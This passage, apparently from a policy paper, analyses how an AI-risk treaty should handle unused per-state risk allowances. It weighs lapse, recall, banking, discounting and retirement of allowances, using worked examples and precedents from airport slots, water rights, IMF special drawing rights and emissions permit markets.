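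The sugar system gives countries no reason to export just to protect their quotas. Haiti and Gabon have never used theirs and still hold them. USTR has identified one possible reform that would change this, recalculating the shares from a more recent base period. GAO recommended in 2023 that both agencies compare the present method with alternatives, and it still listed those recommendations as open in spring 2026. If exporters expected a recalculation, they would have a reason to ship sugar at a loss beforehand. Shares based on population avoid this problem because a state's population is the same whether or not it uses its allowances.

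### Airport slots: using a share to keep it

A slot at a busy European airport is permission to take off or land at a particular time. An airline normally has to use at least 80% of its slots over a six-month season or risk losing them to rivals (Fortune, 2022). Unlike a sugar exporter, the airline might not get them back the next year.

The pandemic made this rule very costly. The EU suspended it on 30 March 2020, and the next day air traffic was 97.1% lower than on the same day in 2019. The European Commission said in a staff document that the suspension was meant to let airlines make sounder financial decisions and to avoid environmental damage from empty flights flown only to keep slots. The rule returned with a 50% threshold for the winter of 2021–22, and the Commission proposed 64% for the following summer. IATA, the airlines' trade association, had argued that any threshold above about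 30% would be a policy failure while demand was so low.

Carsten Spohr, Lufthansa's chief executive, said his company would have to operate 18,000 "extra, unnecessary" flights that winter to keep its slots. AVweb's *European Slot Flights Outrage Environmentalists* mentions reports of up to 100,000 empty flights across Europe.

These figures are weak evidence. Lufthansa wanted a looser rule, and its spokesperson told DW that the 18,000 flights were not empty but open for booking, with weak demand. Ryanair's chief executive replied that Lufthansa should sell the seats cheaply, according to City A.M.'s *Ryanair calls on EU to ignore ghost flights claims*. Commission officials told Fortune that demand was not the problem. They could point to air traffic at 77% of its 2019 level in early January 2022, and to an exception for airlines affected by flight bans. Still, the Commission took the incentive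 seriously enough to suspend the whole rule in 2020, so the dispute is mainly about how many flights there were.

If Lufthansa was right about even some of them, the threat of losing slots under the rule increased flying without any slots changing hands.

A state facing a similar rule would make a simple comparison. Suppose it would have to use k more allowances than it wants in order to keep its entitlement, at a cost of c each. If it doesn't, it will lose the entitlement with probability q, and the entitlement is worth V to it in the future. Using the extra allowances pays if

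k × c < q × V

Defensive use is never worthwhile under temporary recall, because q is zero. It could bring large gains under permanent loss, because V grows as the limit tightens. C and D can see that A and B will want twice as many allowances every year.

Suppose the treaty copies the airport rule, so that a state keeps its whole share if it uses at least 80% of it and loses the share otherwise. To keep their shares, C has to use 14.4 allowances when it wanted to use 2, and the states in D have to use 48 when they wanted to use 3. In the extreme case, all of these states use the required number.

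| Rule | Used in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Three years | A and B's use in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | 27 | 27 | 27 | 81 | 22 |
| Temporary recall | 55 | 100 | 100 | 255 | 95 |
| Permanent loss below 80%, every state in C and D defends its share | 84.4 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 253.2 | 22 |

The last row has almost the same risk as temporary recall, but no state gives up an allowance, so A and B get nothing beyond their original 22. C and D triple the world's risk to protect shares they don't need. Real states would probably defend only part of their shares, and many couldn't afford even that.

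A state with little AI of its own could still use its allowances to avoid losing them. If the treaty charged risk to the country where the computers are, the state could invite foreign data centres. It would be much cheaper to let developers drop safeguards, which would use more allowances because allowances measure risk. Airlines can also lose airport slots they don't use, but they have to run flights to keep them.

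### Water rights: losing what you save

Use-it-or-lose-it rules are much older in the water law of the western United States, where the earliest claims have priority in a drought and a holder who stops using water may forfeit some or all of the right. According to National Law Review's *The Purposeful Tension Within the Doctrine of Beneficial Use*, nearly all western states have such a rule, which is meant to stop people from holding water rights for speculation.

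*Use it or Lose it* (Yoder, 2024) models the forfeiture of unused water rights. Settlers arrive in a river basin one after another, and each must build ditches to claim water. As more of the water is claimed, new claims become less secure, so newcomers will pay more for old ones. Without a forfeiture rule, early settlers build too many ditches so that they can claim more water than they can use and sell the rest later. With a strict rule, they overwater their crops instead, and they waste more as the risk of forfeiture rises. The rule does the most good early on, while there is still water left to claim. Yoder argues that this fits the history, since the early West adopted forfeiture everywhere and legislators now often propose to abolish it.

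The argument for forfeiture is weaker for AI allowances. A state can't claim more than its population entitles it to, however early it claims, so there is no rush to claim allowances that forfeiture would need to prevent. Forfeiture would still give states an incentive to waste allowances to avoid losing them.

In *Does the "Use it or lose it" doctrine have teeth?*, Yourek, Haller and colleagues (2024) studied water rights in Washington State whose holders had asked to change them, for example by drawing the water from a different place. Such a request triggers a review, and holders can lose part of the right if they haven't used it for five years. About 10% of the changed rights were reduced between 1967 and 1999, compared with 35% between 2001 and 2019. The researchers attribute the increase to more staff, a shift towards finding non-use through these reviews, and stricter laws and court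 rulings. Rights reduced after 2000 lost an average of 36% to 49% of their volume, depending on the region.

Yourek and colleagues counted cuts in rights but did not measure whether total water use rose. Where farmers have already claimed a whole river, forfeited water usually goes to the next holders in line, so little of it stays in the river. The number of Washington farmers who overwater to protect their rights is also unknown. Yoder's prediction that they do comes from an unfinished model.

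The review starts when the holder of a water right asks for a change, so the threat of forfeiture could discourage people from selling water at all. Yourek and colleagues suggest more exemptions for this reason. Under an AI treaty, states might likewise keep their allowances rather than ask to transfer them if a request triggered an audit of past use.

Many old water rights in eastern Washington allow for more water than modern irrigation needs, and when officials approved changes they often cut the right to the modern amount. If an AI treaty permanently took back unused shares, a state that halved its risk through better safeguards would lose the half it had saved, because the registry would list it as unused. This would discourage states from improving their safeguards, which the treaty is supposed to encourage.

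### Special drawing rights: asking holders to pass on their share

A regime could also ask states to give up unused shares voluntarily. Governments tried this with special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) creates and distributes to its members, who can exchange it for dollars, euros and other major currencies. In August 2021 the IMF issued its largest ever allocation, SDR 456.5 billion (about $650 billion), according to its *Special Drawing Rights*. Richer countries had little need for theirs, and in November 2021 the G20 promised to pass on $100 billion to developing countries. The IMF did not test whether countries had left their SDRs unused, and it had no power to take any back.

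The Center for Global Development's *Recycled SDRs* (2025) reports that by mid-2025 countries had passed SDR 67 billion, about 15% of the allocation, to two IMF trusts that lend to poorer members. Only about SDR 37 billion was available for lending, because the trusts put the rest into reserves and buffers that protect the contributing countries. The trusts had promised borrowers SDR 26 billion and paid out SDR 16 billion.

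Even that overstates the extra lending. One of the two trusts already had SDR 16 billion to lend before the new money arrived, and had committed only SDR 15.3 billion since. The other trust, which was new, had paid out SDR 4.3 billion, about 1% of the 2021 allocation. Lending has grown since then, and by September 2026 the older trust had committed about $39 billion in loans to 57 countries, a total the IMF counts from 2020.

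Reallocation increased the use of special drawing rights (SDRs) slowly and only slightly. Holders had no reason to spend SDRs to avoid losing them, because nobody could take them away.

If an AI treaty asked states to pass on unused shares voluntarily, C and D could refuse, or attach conditions such as a safety standard for the developer that receives the allowances. The gifts would go from poorer states to the two AI powers, so an appeal to generosity would be less persuasive than if they went the other way. A and B would have to offer something in return.

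### Is an unused allowance wasted?

Supporters of reallocation can argue that the world has already decided how much risk it will accept. If 100 allowances a year are tolerable, letting 73 expire gives up whatever A and B would have done with them, which might include faster medical research. It would also be odd to refuse A a sixth allowance while C has 16 that it will never use. A recall moves allowances to the states that value them most, and it prevents C from withholding them to win a political favour from A.

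Taking back unused slots works well at airports. An idle slot at a crowded airport keeps a competitor out and helps hardly anyone, apart from neighbours, who hear less noise, and the climate, which is spared one flight's emissions. An unused risk allowance, by contrast, lowers the chance of catastrophe for everyone in the world, including the people of A and B, and so makes the world safer than the limit requires.

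In the worked example, reallocation puts 174 more allowances to use, which adds about 0.17 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, this adds about 1,700 expected deaths over three years. If it would kill everyone, this adds about 14 million, nearly 11 million of them in C and D.

An auction wouldn't fix this by itself. A pays whatever it takes to outbid B, so the price need not reflect the harm. For a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people, each allowance used means 80,000 expected deaths, and neither bidder has any reason to count deaths outside its own borders. If C and D were the sellers, they could set a minimum price that covers their share of the harm, but under a compulsory recall they aren't.

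The best reply is that if the world is better off when allowances go unused, the limit is too high, and states should lower it openly rather than rely on most countries lacking chips. That is partly right, but it assumes that states set the limit correctly and can easily change it. If they set it too high by mistake, letting unused allowances lapse leaves some of the excess unused, while reallocating them ensures that states use nearly all of it.

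The example doesn't put a value on the benefits of AI, so they could still outweigh the extra risk. But that would have to be shown for each additional allowance, and a recall rule reallocates allowances without requiring it.

Western water law partly avoids the problem. Yoder notes that it accepts keeping water in the stream for the ecosystem as a use, so a holder with that kind of right can leave the water in the river without forfeiting it. An AI treaty could similarly count deliberate non-use as a use, which would let C keep its 16 allowances away from A and B without building a data centre.

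## Saving unused shares for later years

State C can also keep its 16 spare allowances away from A and B by saving them. Under a banking rule, an allowance issued in year 1 is still valid in any later year. C would start year 2 with its new share of 18 plus the 16 it saved, for a total of 34.

A state that borrows does the opposite, using part of a future share now and having that much less later. Regulators often allow banking but rarely allow borrowing. Ellerman and Trotignon (2009), in *Cross Border Trading and Borrowing in the EU ETS*, attribute this to a fear that borrowers will keep postponing their cuts and may never repay.

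There would be good reason to fear that a state borrowing AI risk allowances from its future shares would never return them. State A wants 210 allowances over the three years of the worked example and receives 15. If it borrowed the other 195, it would owe 39 years of its future shares. The government that signed the treaty would be long gone by then, and a country that had built up a large lead in AI might refuse to return what it owed. The allowances would also go unreturned if the borrowed risk led to a catastrophe.

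Banking is much safer, at least at first. If states can save their allowances but can't transfer them, the world still uses 81 over three years, the same number as when unused allowances lapse, but the other 219 don't expire. At the end of year 3, C holds 48 of these and D holds 171. Together, these saved allowances permit a further 0.22% chance of catastrophe at any time the holders choose.

### Why holders save

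Suppose permits trade at $100, the interest rate is 5%, and everyone expects a price of $120 next year. Saving a permit earns 20%, far more than money in the bank, so holders keep permits off the market. This year's price rises because fewer permits are for sale, and next year's expected price falls because the saved permits will add to the supply. Holders keep saving until the expected gain falls to 5%, for example with a price of $110 this year and $115.50 next year.

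Economists had long applied this reasoning to mines, whose owners can leave ore in the ground if they expect its price to rise. Rubin (1996), in *A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing*, and Cronshaw and Kruse in the same year extended it to pollution permits. Schennach (1998), in *The Economics of Pollution Permit Banking in the Context of Title IV*, restates the condition, which amounts to

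m(t+1) = (1 + r) × m(t) − μ(t)

Here m(t) is the cost of cutting one more unit of pollution in year t, which equals the permit price in a well-functioning market, and r is the interest rate. The last term, μ, is zero as long as holders are carrying permits forward, so the price rises at the interest rate. When the saved permits run out, μ becomes positive and the price rises more slowly than the interest rate. Holders would then like to borrow permits from future years but can't.

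When the future is uncertain, the expected price has to rise at the interest rate plus a premium for the risk of holding permits.

Banking makes yearly limits much less meaningful. Schennach considers a programme with a generous first phase and a strict second one, and finds that if owners save from the start, the outcome depends only on the total number of extra permits in the first phase, not on the years in which the regulator issues them. An AI treaty with unrestricted banking would therefore limit the risk over the whole period but not the risk in any one year.

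In the worked example, once states can both save allowances and transfer them freely, they end up using every allowance issued. In the simplest version, states save only what nobody wants that year. In year 1 they use 55 allowances and save 45. In year 2 they want 105, so they use all 100 new allowances and 5 saved ones, which leaves 40. In year 3, A and B want far more than anyone can supply, so the world uses all 140 available allowances, bringing the three-year total to 300.

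The year 3 figure is 40% above the yearly limit. Without banking, the total under free transfers is 255. Banking the 45 allowances left over from year 1 removes the only slack in the limit.

Holders who look ahead would save even more. C and D can see A and B will badly need allowances in year 3, so they have no reason to give them away in year 1. Suppose a user's first allowance is worth the same every year, each further one is worth steadily less, and any beyond the amount wanted are worth nothing. At an interest rate of 5%, the world would then use about 46 allowances in year 1, 87 in year 2 and 167 in year 3. The total is still 300, but more than half of the risk falls in the last year.

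### Exchange rates between years

Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, found that firms free to move emissions between periods will often pollute more early on, and less later, than is best for society. A firm that puts off an expensive cut earns interest on the money while other people suffer the pollution. If each ton does the same harm every year, its price should stay level, but in a free market the price rises at the interest rate and so starts too low.

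Kling and Rubin proposed a modified form of banking to correct this. Leiby and Rubin (2001) generalised the idea in *Intertemporal permit trading for the control of greenhouse gas emissions*, showing that a regulator can achieve the best path of emissions by choosing the right total and the right exchange rate between periods. For greenhouse gases, that rate depends on how the harm from a ton emitted today compares with the discounted harm from a ton emitted later, and on how fast the gas leaves the atmosphere.

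If one saved permit turns into R permits next year, holders save until

price next year / price this year = (1 + r) / R

R is the number of permits a holder gets next year for each permit saved this year. If interest is 5% and R = 1, the permit price rises at the interest rate. With R = 1.05, the price stays level, as Kling and Rubin's problem requires. With R = 0.5, saving a permit that someone would buy today is profitable only if next year's price is more than 2.1 times this year's.

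How much a saved allowance for AI risk should be worth in later years depends on how the treaty values future lives. An allowance used in year 3 causes as many expected deaths as one used in year 1, if the population hasn't changed. If the treaty discounts deaths at the same 5% a year as money, later deaths count for less, and a saved allowance should grow by 5% a year. If the treaty counts a death in year 3 as much as one in year 1, a saved allowance should still be worth exactly one when it is used. The second approach seems better for a treaty about catastrophes, and it keeps the total risk at the agreed level.

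Neither view justifies discounting saved allowances. The case for a discount is that it lowers the total used and makes the last year less dangerous. If saved allowances count half, the 45 left over from year 1 become 22.5. States use 5 of these in year 2 and the remaining 17.5 in year 3, when the world uses 117.5. Over the three years the world uses 277.5 allowances, and the discount cancels the other 22.5.

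(That assumes the registry halves each saved allowance only once and states spend new allowances before saved ones. If they spent the saved ones first, they would have to save new ones in year 2, and the registry would halve those too.)

| Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Used in all | What happens to the rest | Chance of catastrophe over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving, no transfers | 27 | 27 | 27 | 81 | 219 still saved | 1 in 1,235 |
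| Free transfers, no saving | 55 | 100 | 100 | 255 | 45 lapse | 1 in 393 |
| Free transfers, states save only what nobody wants | 55 | 105 | 140 | 300 | nothing left | 1 in 334 |
| Free transfers, states save with year 3 in mind | 46 | 87 | 167 | 300 | nothing left | 1 in 334 |
| Free transfers, saved allowances count half | 55 | 105 | 117.5 | 277.5 | 22.5 cancelled | 1 in 361 |

The halving barely reduces the amount saved in year 1, because the limit is slack and the spare allowances have no better use. But it would discourage states from saving much more than that.

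### Sulphur dioxide: early cuts and a large bank

The US Acid Rain Program began capping sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1995. Each permit covered one ton, and owners could save permits but not borrow them. Until 1999 the cap applied only to the dirtiest generating units, mainly 263 large ones. From 2000 it covered more than 2,000 units and was much tighter. Owners knew about the change in advance, so the theory predicted that they would cut emissions early and save permits for the stricter years.

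*The Efficiency and Robustness of Allowance Banking* (Ellerman and Montero, 2005) reports that owners had saved 11.65 million permits by the end of 1999, 30% of all those issued. Without the programme, the units covered would have emitted about 48 million tons from 1995 to 1999. Their permits allowed 38 million and they emitted about 27 million, so they cut roughly twice as much as the law required. Between 2000 and 2002, owners used 3.7 million of the saved permits to emit more than the new cap alone allowed.

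Banking made sulphur dioxide emissions fall sooner than they had to, which was good for people living downwind in the 1990s. But each saved permit still allowed a ton of pollution later, so banking by itself didn't reduce the total.

The early forecasts were poor. Estimates of how many permits owners would save ranged from 2 million to 10 million, and one consultancy predicted 15 million. Observers expected a price of $250 or more, but permits sold for $131 at the first government auction in 1993 and for under $70 in early 1996. Prices were lower than expected partly because railway deregulation had made it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal to the Midwest, so pollution there was falling anyway.

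Many economists, including Ellerman and Montero, concluded that owners had saved too many permits because they had ordered expensive equipment and signed long coal contracts in the expectation of high prices, and couldn't easily reverse either. Ellerman and Montero changed their minds after modelling the decision. Owners were saving to soften the jump in costs in 2000, and a lower starting level of pollution makes compliance cheaper both before and after the jump. When the two economists raised or lowered the starting level by 20% in the model, owners' 1995 pollution cuts ranged from 1.8 million to 5.4 million tons, but the number of permits saved that year stayed at about 2.1 million.

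The size of a bank of unused allowances is poor evidence of how hard its holders tried. Ellerman and Montero warn that the stable bank depended on features peculiar to the programme they studied, and the warning applies even more to an AI treaty. Countries C and D would accumulate the largest savings in the world without giving anything up.

The evidence that owners saved about the right amount is decent but not conclusive. The observed bank matches the model if the interest rate is 4% and pollution without the programme would have grown by 0.65% a year, both reasonable figures for the time. Other reasonable figures produce larger or smaller banks, so owners could have saved noticeably more or less and still have matched the model.

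After 2000, owners spent their savings more slowly than the model predicted, using 1.25 million saved permits in the first year instead of 1.71 million, possibly because Congress was considering proposals to lower the cap by about two-thirds. If old permits stay valid under a stricter cap, owners who expect one have a reason to save them, which reduces pollution now. If old permits become worthless, owners have a reason to use them all first. An AI treaty that announced a stricter limit and voided all savings could cause a burst of risky activity just before the new limit took effect.

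### The EU's first phase: permits with no future

The EU carbon market's first phase ran from 2005 to 2007. Companies could save permits from one year to the next and borrow from the following year's allocation, but they couldn't carry unused permits into 2008.

The phase began with the over-allocation that Christoph describes. Governments authorised 6,523 million permits, and Ellerman and Trotignon found that companies handed in 6,145 million. The other 378 million, about 6%, expired. According to Ifri, a French research institute, the price fell from €30 to €10 in spring 2006, after leaks suggested that several countries had more spare permits than expected, and later dropped below 20 cents. The European Commission puts the price at zero in 2007.

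The surplus and the expiry date each caused part of the fall in price. If companies could have used spare 2007 permits in 2008, when the cap was lower, the permits would have kept some value. *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions*, a statistical study of the first phase, finds that the decisions by France and Poland to ban banking help explain the low prices.

The collapse in permit prices is usually counted as a failure, because a company that can buy a permit for a few cents has no financial reason to cut its emissions. But the 378 million permits also lapsed, while free banking would have let companies use them to emit another 378 million tons later. Letting allowances lapse would have the same advantage in an AI treaty meant to limit total risk. The disadvantage is that a worthless allowance gives a developer no reason to improve its safeguards, which would matter most in year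 1, when the limit is slack.

The first phase also shows that free transfers don't put every spare permit to use. Countries whose companies were short of permits overall imported more than they seemed to need, because some of their companies left spare permits unused. An AI market with four well-informed players would probably waste fewer, but the world might still use slightly less than 300.

### Limits on saving: smog and tuna

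Regulators can allow banking and still stop everyone from spending their savings at once. The NOx Budget Trading Program, which the US Environmental Protection Agency ran from 2003 to 2008, capped summer emissions of nitrogen oxides from power stations and other large plants in the eastern United States. These gases help to form smog in summer. Smog depends on each summer's emissions, so a clean summer followed by a very dirty one could do more harm than two average ones.

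The agency responded with a rule called progressive flow control, which applied whenever the saved permits exceeded 10% of the next summer's budget. The agency divided 10% of the budget by the number of saved permits to get the fraction of each owner's savings that still counted in full. If owners used the rest, they had to hand in two permits for each ton.

In the worked example, the threshold would be 10 allowances. After year 1 the states have saved 45, of which 10 count in full and 35 count half. They need only 5 of these in year 2, and they use ones that count in full. In year 3 they have 40 left, of which 10 count in full and 30 count half, so their savings are worth 25 allowances on top of the 100 new ones. The world therefore uses 125 allowances in year 3 and 285 in all, which carries a 1 in 351 chance of catastrophe.

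Flow control is gentler than halving all savings, because a state that saves a few allowances in case its plans change would lose nothing unless the world's total savings were large. The drawback is that the discount on one state's savings depends on how much everyone else has saved. If D saves a lot, C's saved allowances lose value too, even if C has saved only a few.

National fishing quotas have a simpler limit on saving. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets catch limits for several species and divides many of them among its members. A member that catches less than its quota can often add the difference to a later year's quota, up to a maximum. The maximum has been 25% of the member's original quota for northern albacore and 10% for western Atlantic bluefin tuna. Both limits keep the catch in any one year close to the level that scientists and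 governments intended.

ICCAT's rule is the nearest equivalent to a cap on savings in an AI treaty, because its quota holders are states. If states couldn't transfer allowances and could carry forward at most 25% of their yearly share, state C could save 4.5 allowances and state D could save 15. Of the 219 allowances the two states leave unused over three years, 199.5 would lapse and 19.5 would remain.

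Tuna left in the sea can breed, so a year of light fishing may leave more fish to catch later, but leaving a risk allowance unused for a year doesn't create any extra room for risk. A cap on savings is therefore easier to justify for AI than for fish, provided that the risk limit was set correctly.

### When the saved allowance permits compute

A permit for a fixed quantity of compute could allow very different amounts of danger depending on the year the owner uses it, whereas a one-ton sulphur dioxide permit allows the same ton of emissions in 1996 or 2002.

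Gan's model of an AI race gives the most detailed account of why. At each moment, a frontier developer creates a hazard of

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

- F is capability, on a scale from 0 (AI can automate machine-learning engineering) to 1 (it outperforms human scientists in every field).
- h(F) is the state hazard, the monthly danger of having a model of that capability in use. Each month brings new opportunities for someone to misuse the model or for it to act against its developers' intentions.
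- k(F) is the step hazard, the danger of each unit of capability gained, which arises because nobody yet knows how a newly trained, stronger model will behave. Multiplying it by the speed of progress, dF/dt, turns it into a monthly figure.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge. It lowers both hazards, and research adds to it over time.

In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the usual pace adds 1.03 to S, which multiplies every later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. If every developer stops capability research for a year but continues safety research, capability is unchanged at the end of the pause, and a month of research with the same compute creates only 36% of the hazard it would have created before the pause. Saving compute is then much safer than using it at once.

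If the rest of the industry races ahead in the meantime, capability rises from 0 to about 0.29 in the first year by Gan's equations. More capable models do research faster, so a given amount of compute then moves the frontier almost twice as far in a month. Each unit of progress is also about 1.9 times as hazardous, even with the extra safety knowledge. If step hazard stays the same fraction of total hazard, a month of research with the saved compute creates almost four times the hazard it would have created a year earlier.

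No exchange rate for saved shares would be right in every case if it were fixed in advance. To set it correctly, the regulator would have to know how fast capability and safety knowledge will grow, and the states' own decisions would determine both during the years they were saving.

These numbers are only as reliable as Gan's inputs. The scale of the hazard comes from the scenario's assumed 75% or 25% chance of catastrophe. The growth of safety knowledge also depends on a judgment in the AI Futures Project's example that strict outside assessments would cut the 75% to about 40%. If that judgment is too optimistic, waiting is worth less, and if safety research achieved nothing, a slower pace would only add months of exposure to the state hazard.

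What people do with the extra time therefore matters a lot. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that safety compute should come early relative to the compute that serves customers, because knowledge gained early makes everything that follows less dangerous. In one version of the paper's model, the developer shifts compute from customers to safety research, and customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the race. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. A treaty that only lets states save compute doesn't require anyone to do this research.

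Progress in algorithms adds to the problem. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. If that rate continued, a permit for 10^25 calculations saved for two years would be enough to reach a capability that required 9 × 10^25 calculations when the permit was issued under the treaty.

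A strict limit on compute wouldn't necessarily stop training methods from improving. Barnett catalogued 36 improvements behind two leading open models and estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each one. About half would have been possible even if nobody could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. A country that saved its compute could therefore probably train a more capable model with it later than it could now.

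One option is to forbid saving. Barnett describes a compute budget that "could be reset at regular intervals", for example 10^21 calculations a month, possibly counted by the chips themselves. Whatever a developer hasn't used by the end of the month lapses. Barnett also considers limiting the hardware each developer may own. This leaves nothing to save, because a chip left idle this year can't run at double speed next year to make up for lost time.

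### When the saved allowance permits risk

A correctly measured probability allowance avoids most of these difficulties because it permits the same amount of risk whenever it is used, whatever has happened to compute, capability or safeguards in the meantime. The registry bases the number of allowances an activity needs on its danger at the time. Suppose a month of research would have used 10 allowances in year 1. After a year's pause in Gan's scenario, the same research would use 3.6, and after a year of racing it would use about 38.

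The order of the years therefore makes no difference to the total risk, so using 55, 105 and 140 allowances is as risky as using 100 every year. If anything, later risk is slightly preferable, since people who die in year 3 live two years longer than people who die in year 1. A one-for-one exchange rate is right for this kind of allowance, and discounting saved allowances just lowers the limit.

Under free banking, safety progress no longer reduces the total risk. If country A halves the danger of its models in year 1, it saves or sells its spare allowances, and somebody uses them in year 3. A cut of two allowances in year 1 doesn't lower the three-year total, because A and B use two more in year 3. This is the waterbed effect spread over time, and it happens even in a year when total risk is below the limit.

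Banking also carries measurement errors into later years. In the earlier example, C declares 2 allowances and secretly uses another 10. If unused shares lapse, the false surplus disappears at the end of the year. If C can save them, the registry credits it with 16 spare allowances when it really has 6, and someone can later use the 10 that C has already used. If C does this every year, the world can take on 330 allowances' worth of risk over three years while the registry records no more than 300.

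The problem is worse for the largest users, A and B. They have a strong incentive to report low estimates of their risk in years when allowances are plentiful and checks are lax, and to save the difference for years when allowances are scarce. A registry could reduce this by crediting savings only after a later audit.

### A late developer's claim

The best argument for banking is about fairness more than efficiency. C uses only 2 of its 18 allowances because it lacks chips and money, but it may well want its own AI industry one day. If its unused allowances lapse every year, equal shares per person are mostly nominal. The people of A use their whole entitlement from the start, while the people of C lose most of theirs each year because they are too poor to use it.

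Saving would let C catch up. If it saved 16 allowances a year for ten years, it would have 160. If it then wanted to use 40 a year, its yearly share would cover 18, and its savings would cover the other 22 for just over seven years. It wouldn't have to buy allowances from richer countries that had used theirs all along, or ask their permission.

A reasonable reply is that C doesn't need the savings. A late developer can copy methods that others have tested and use the safety knowledge they have built up. In Gan's terms, S is higher when C starts, and C takes steps that the leaders have already taken. Its 18 allowances a year might therefore cover much more development than they would today. If so, C's main use for the 160 would be to sell them to A and B, and the world would run the extra risk without C building anything with them.

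The other objection is to the size of the stock. Together, C and D would save 73 allowances a year, or 730 over ten years, which is more than seven times the annual limit. Those allowances would permit a 0.73% chance of catastrophe. Even if C and D never used them, the other states would have to plan for the possibility that they might.

The other states might also refuse to honour the saved allowances. When C wanted to use its savings, the AI powers could change the treaty to cap them or cancel part of the stock. Governments have already argued for years over how many saved national carbon allowances should remain valid. A poor country that accepts future allowances instead of payment now is trusting other states to honour them when it is rich enough to use them.

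A treaty could honour most of the claim with fewer drawbacks. It could allow only the state that saved an allowance to use it, so that C's reserve can't end up with A, and make savings expire after, say, five years. C could then hold at most 80 saved allowances and D 285. If withdrawals were also limited to, for example, half a state's yearly share, C could use up to 27 allowances in a year. That would be enough to start an industry, but less than the 40 a year it might eventually want.

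## Retiring unused shares for good

Saved allowances can still permit risk years later, so saving protects C from A and B's activity only while C keeps them. C could instead retire its 16 spare allowances, so that neither another state nor a later government of C could ever use them.

### How an allowance goes out of existence

In a treaty registry, every allowance would have a serial number, a year of issue and an owner. To retire one, the owner would tell the registry to move it to a cancellation account, which never releases allowances. If the registry published the serial numbers, anyone could check that no project later handed in a cancelled allowance.

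The EU carbon market works roughly this way. *Transfer, surrender and cancellation of allowances*, Article 12 of the EU's emissions trading directive, obliges governments to ensure that permits "will be cancelled at any time at the request of the person holding them". The holder doesn't have to own a factory or give a reason. The article's next sentence lets governments cancel permits when they close power stations, as Germany has done. Under *Deletion of allowances*, an article in the market's 2011 registry rules, the registry moves the permits to a deletion account, and nobody may count them as covering emissions. Otherwise, a company could use the same permit both to cover its emissions and to claim credit for cancelling it.

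Some retirements in the US sulphur dioxide programme have depended on the holder's promise to keep the permits. The Adirondack Council, an environmental group, received 1,925 permits from the settlement of a lawsuit over an Ohio coal plant. According to North Country Now, the permits never expire, so the Council agreed to hold them in trust forever without reselling them or giving them away.

A promise like that would be less secure coming from a state. A charity that exists to retire permits has little reason to sell them, but a government that had promised to leave 160 allowances unused could lose an election to a party that wants to sell them. Cancelling the allowances would prevent that sale, but C couldn't get them back if it wanted an AI industry later, so it would give up the late developer's claim that saving them would protect. Its future shares would be unaffected. C would still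 receive 18 new allowances the next year and could decide again what to do with them.

The treaty would have to settle who may retire allowances. If only the states that first received them could do so, retirement would depend on a few governments. If buyers could too, a charity or a worried government could buy allowances from state C and cancel them. State A could also buy and cancel allowances to keep its rival B short of them. That would lower the world's risk as well, but B would be unlikely to see it as a safety measure.

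### What holders and buyers have retired so far

Two years before the sulphur dioxide cap took effect, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that a campaigner named Webster wanted non-profit groups to own 10% of the available permits. His group had bought one permit for $350, while the government had sold 150,010 at auction that March. He also hoped to persuade power companies to donate permits in return for tax relief.

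The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told the public how to take part in retiring permits. Its *Buying Allowances* explained that keeping a permit off the market has the same environmental effect whether the buyer gets it at auction, from a broker or through an environmental group. The EPA also listed organisations that retire permits. One of them, the Clean Air Conservancy, issued a certificate that people could give as a present.

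Their purchases were tiny. In EPA's *2007 Acid Rain Allowance Auction Results*, the highest bid is $1,120 for a single permit, from a student environmental group at Washington College. A Cornell University class bought one permit, the Conservancy's trust bought three and the Acid Rain Retirement Fund bought 12, for a total of 17 of the 125,000 on sale. The Adirondack Council got 113 times as many from one lawsuit. Israel (2007) studied such purchases in detail in *Environmental participation in the U.S. sulfur allowance auctions*. According to Ferrari, Mekni and colleagues (2010), in *Du bien-fondé de la participation des citoyens aux marchés de permis d'émissions*, she found them negligible.

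Europe's record is similar. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) reports that 739,044 permits were cancelled under Article 12(4) from 2013 to 2025, out of a supply of 20.59 billion. At the average rate of emissions over those years, the cancelled permits would have covered the whole market for a little over four hours.

Anyone in Europe with spare permits has been free to cancel them, but hardly anyone has. States C and D would be in a much better position than a charity, because they would already own 73 spare allowances a year and wouldn't need to raise money to buy them. But they would still give up whatever A and B would have paid for them.

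### Would anyone have used it?

Retiring an allowance lowers the world's risk only if somebody would otherwise have used it. Under the lapse rule, nobody would have, so retiring it has no effect. Under the other rules, the effect depends on the year.

Suppose C retires its 16 spare allowances every year, or 48 in all, and the regime reallocates D's as before. C has to retire them before the recall date, because after that they are in the pool.

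| Rule | C retires | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Used in all | Use prevented | Chance of catastrophe over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | 48 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 81 | 0 | 1 in 1,235 |
| Recall, no saving | 0 | 55 | 100 | 100 | 255 | | 1 in 393 |
| Recall, no saving | 48 | 55 | 84 | 84 | 223 | 32 | 1 in 449 |
| Free transfers and saving | 0 | 55 | 105 | 140 | 300 | | 1 in 334 |
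| Free transfers and saving | 48 | 55 | 105 | 92 | 252 | 48 | 1 in 397 |

If states can't save allowances, retiring 48 prevents only 32 from being used. In year 1 the states want 55, and 84 are still available after C retires 16, so A and B get everything they ask for. C's 16 would have expired anyway.

With saving, all 48 retired allowances reduce use. States have 29 allowances left after year 1 instead of 45. They use 21 of them in year 2 and the last 8 in year 3, when C's earlier retirements finally take effect. Each retired allowance therefore reduces use by more, on average, when states can save. The world is still worse off than without saving, because states use 252 allowances instead of 223.

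If S is the number of allowances nobody wants in a year and states can't save, retiring R allowances lowers that year's use by

R − S, or by nothing if R is smaller than S

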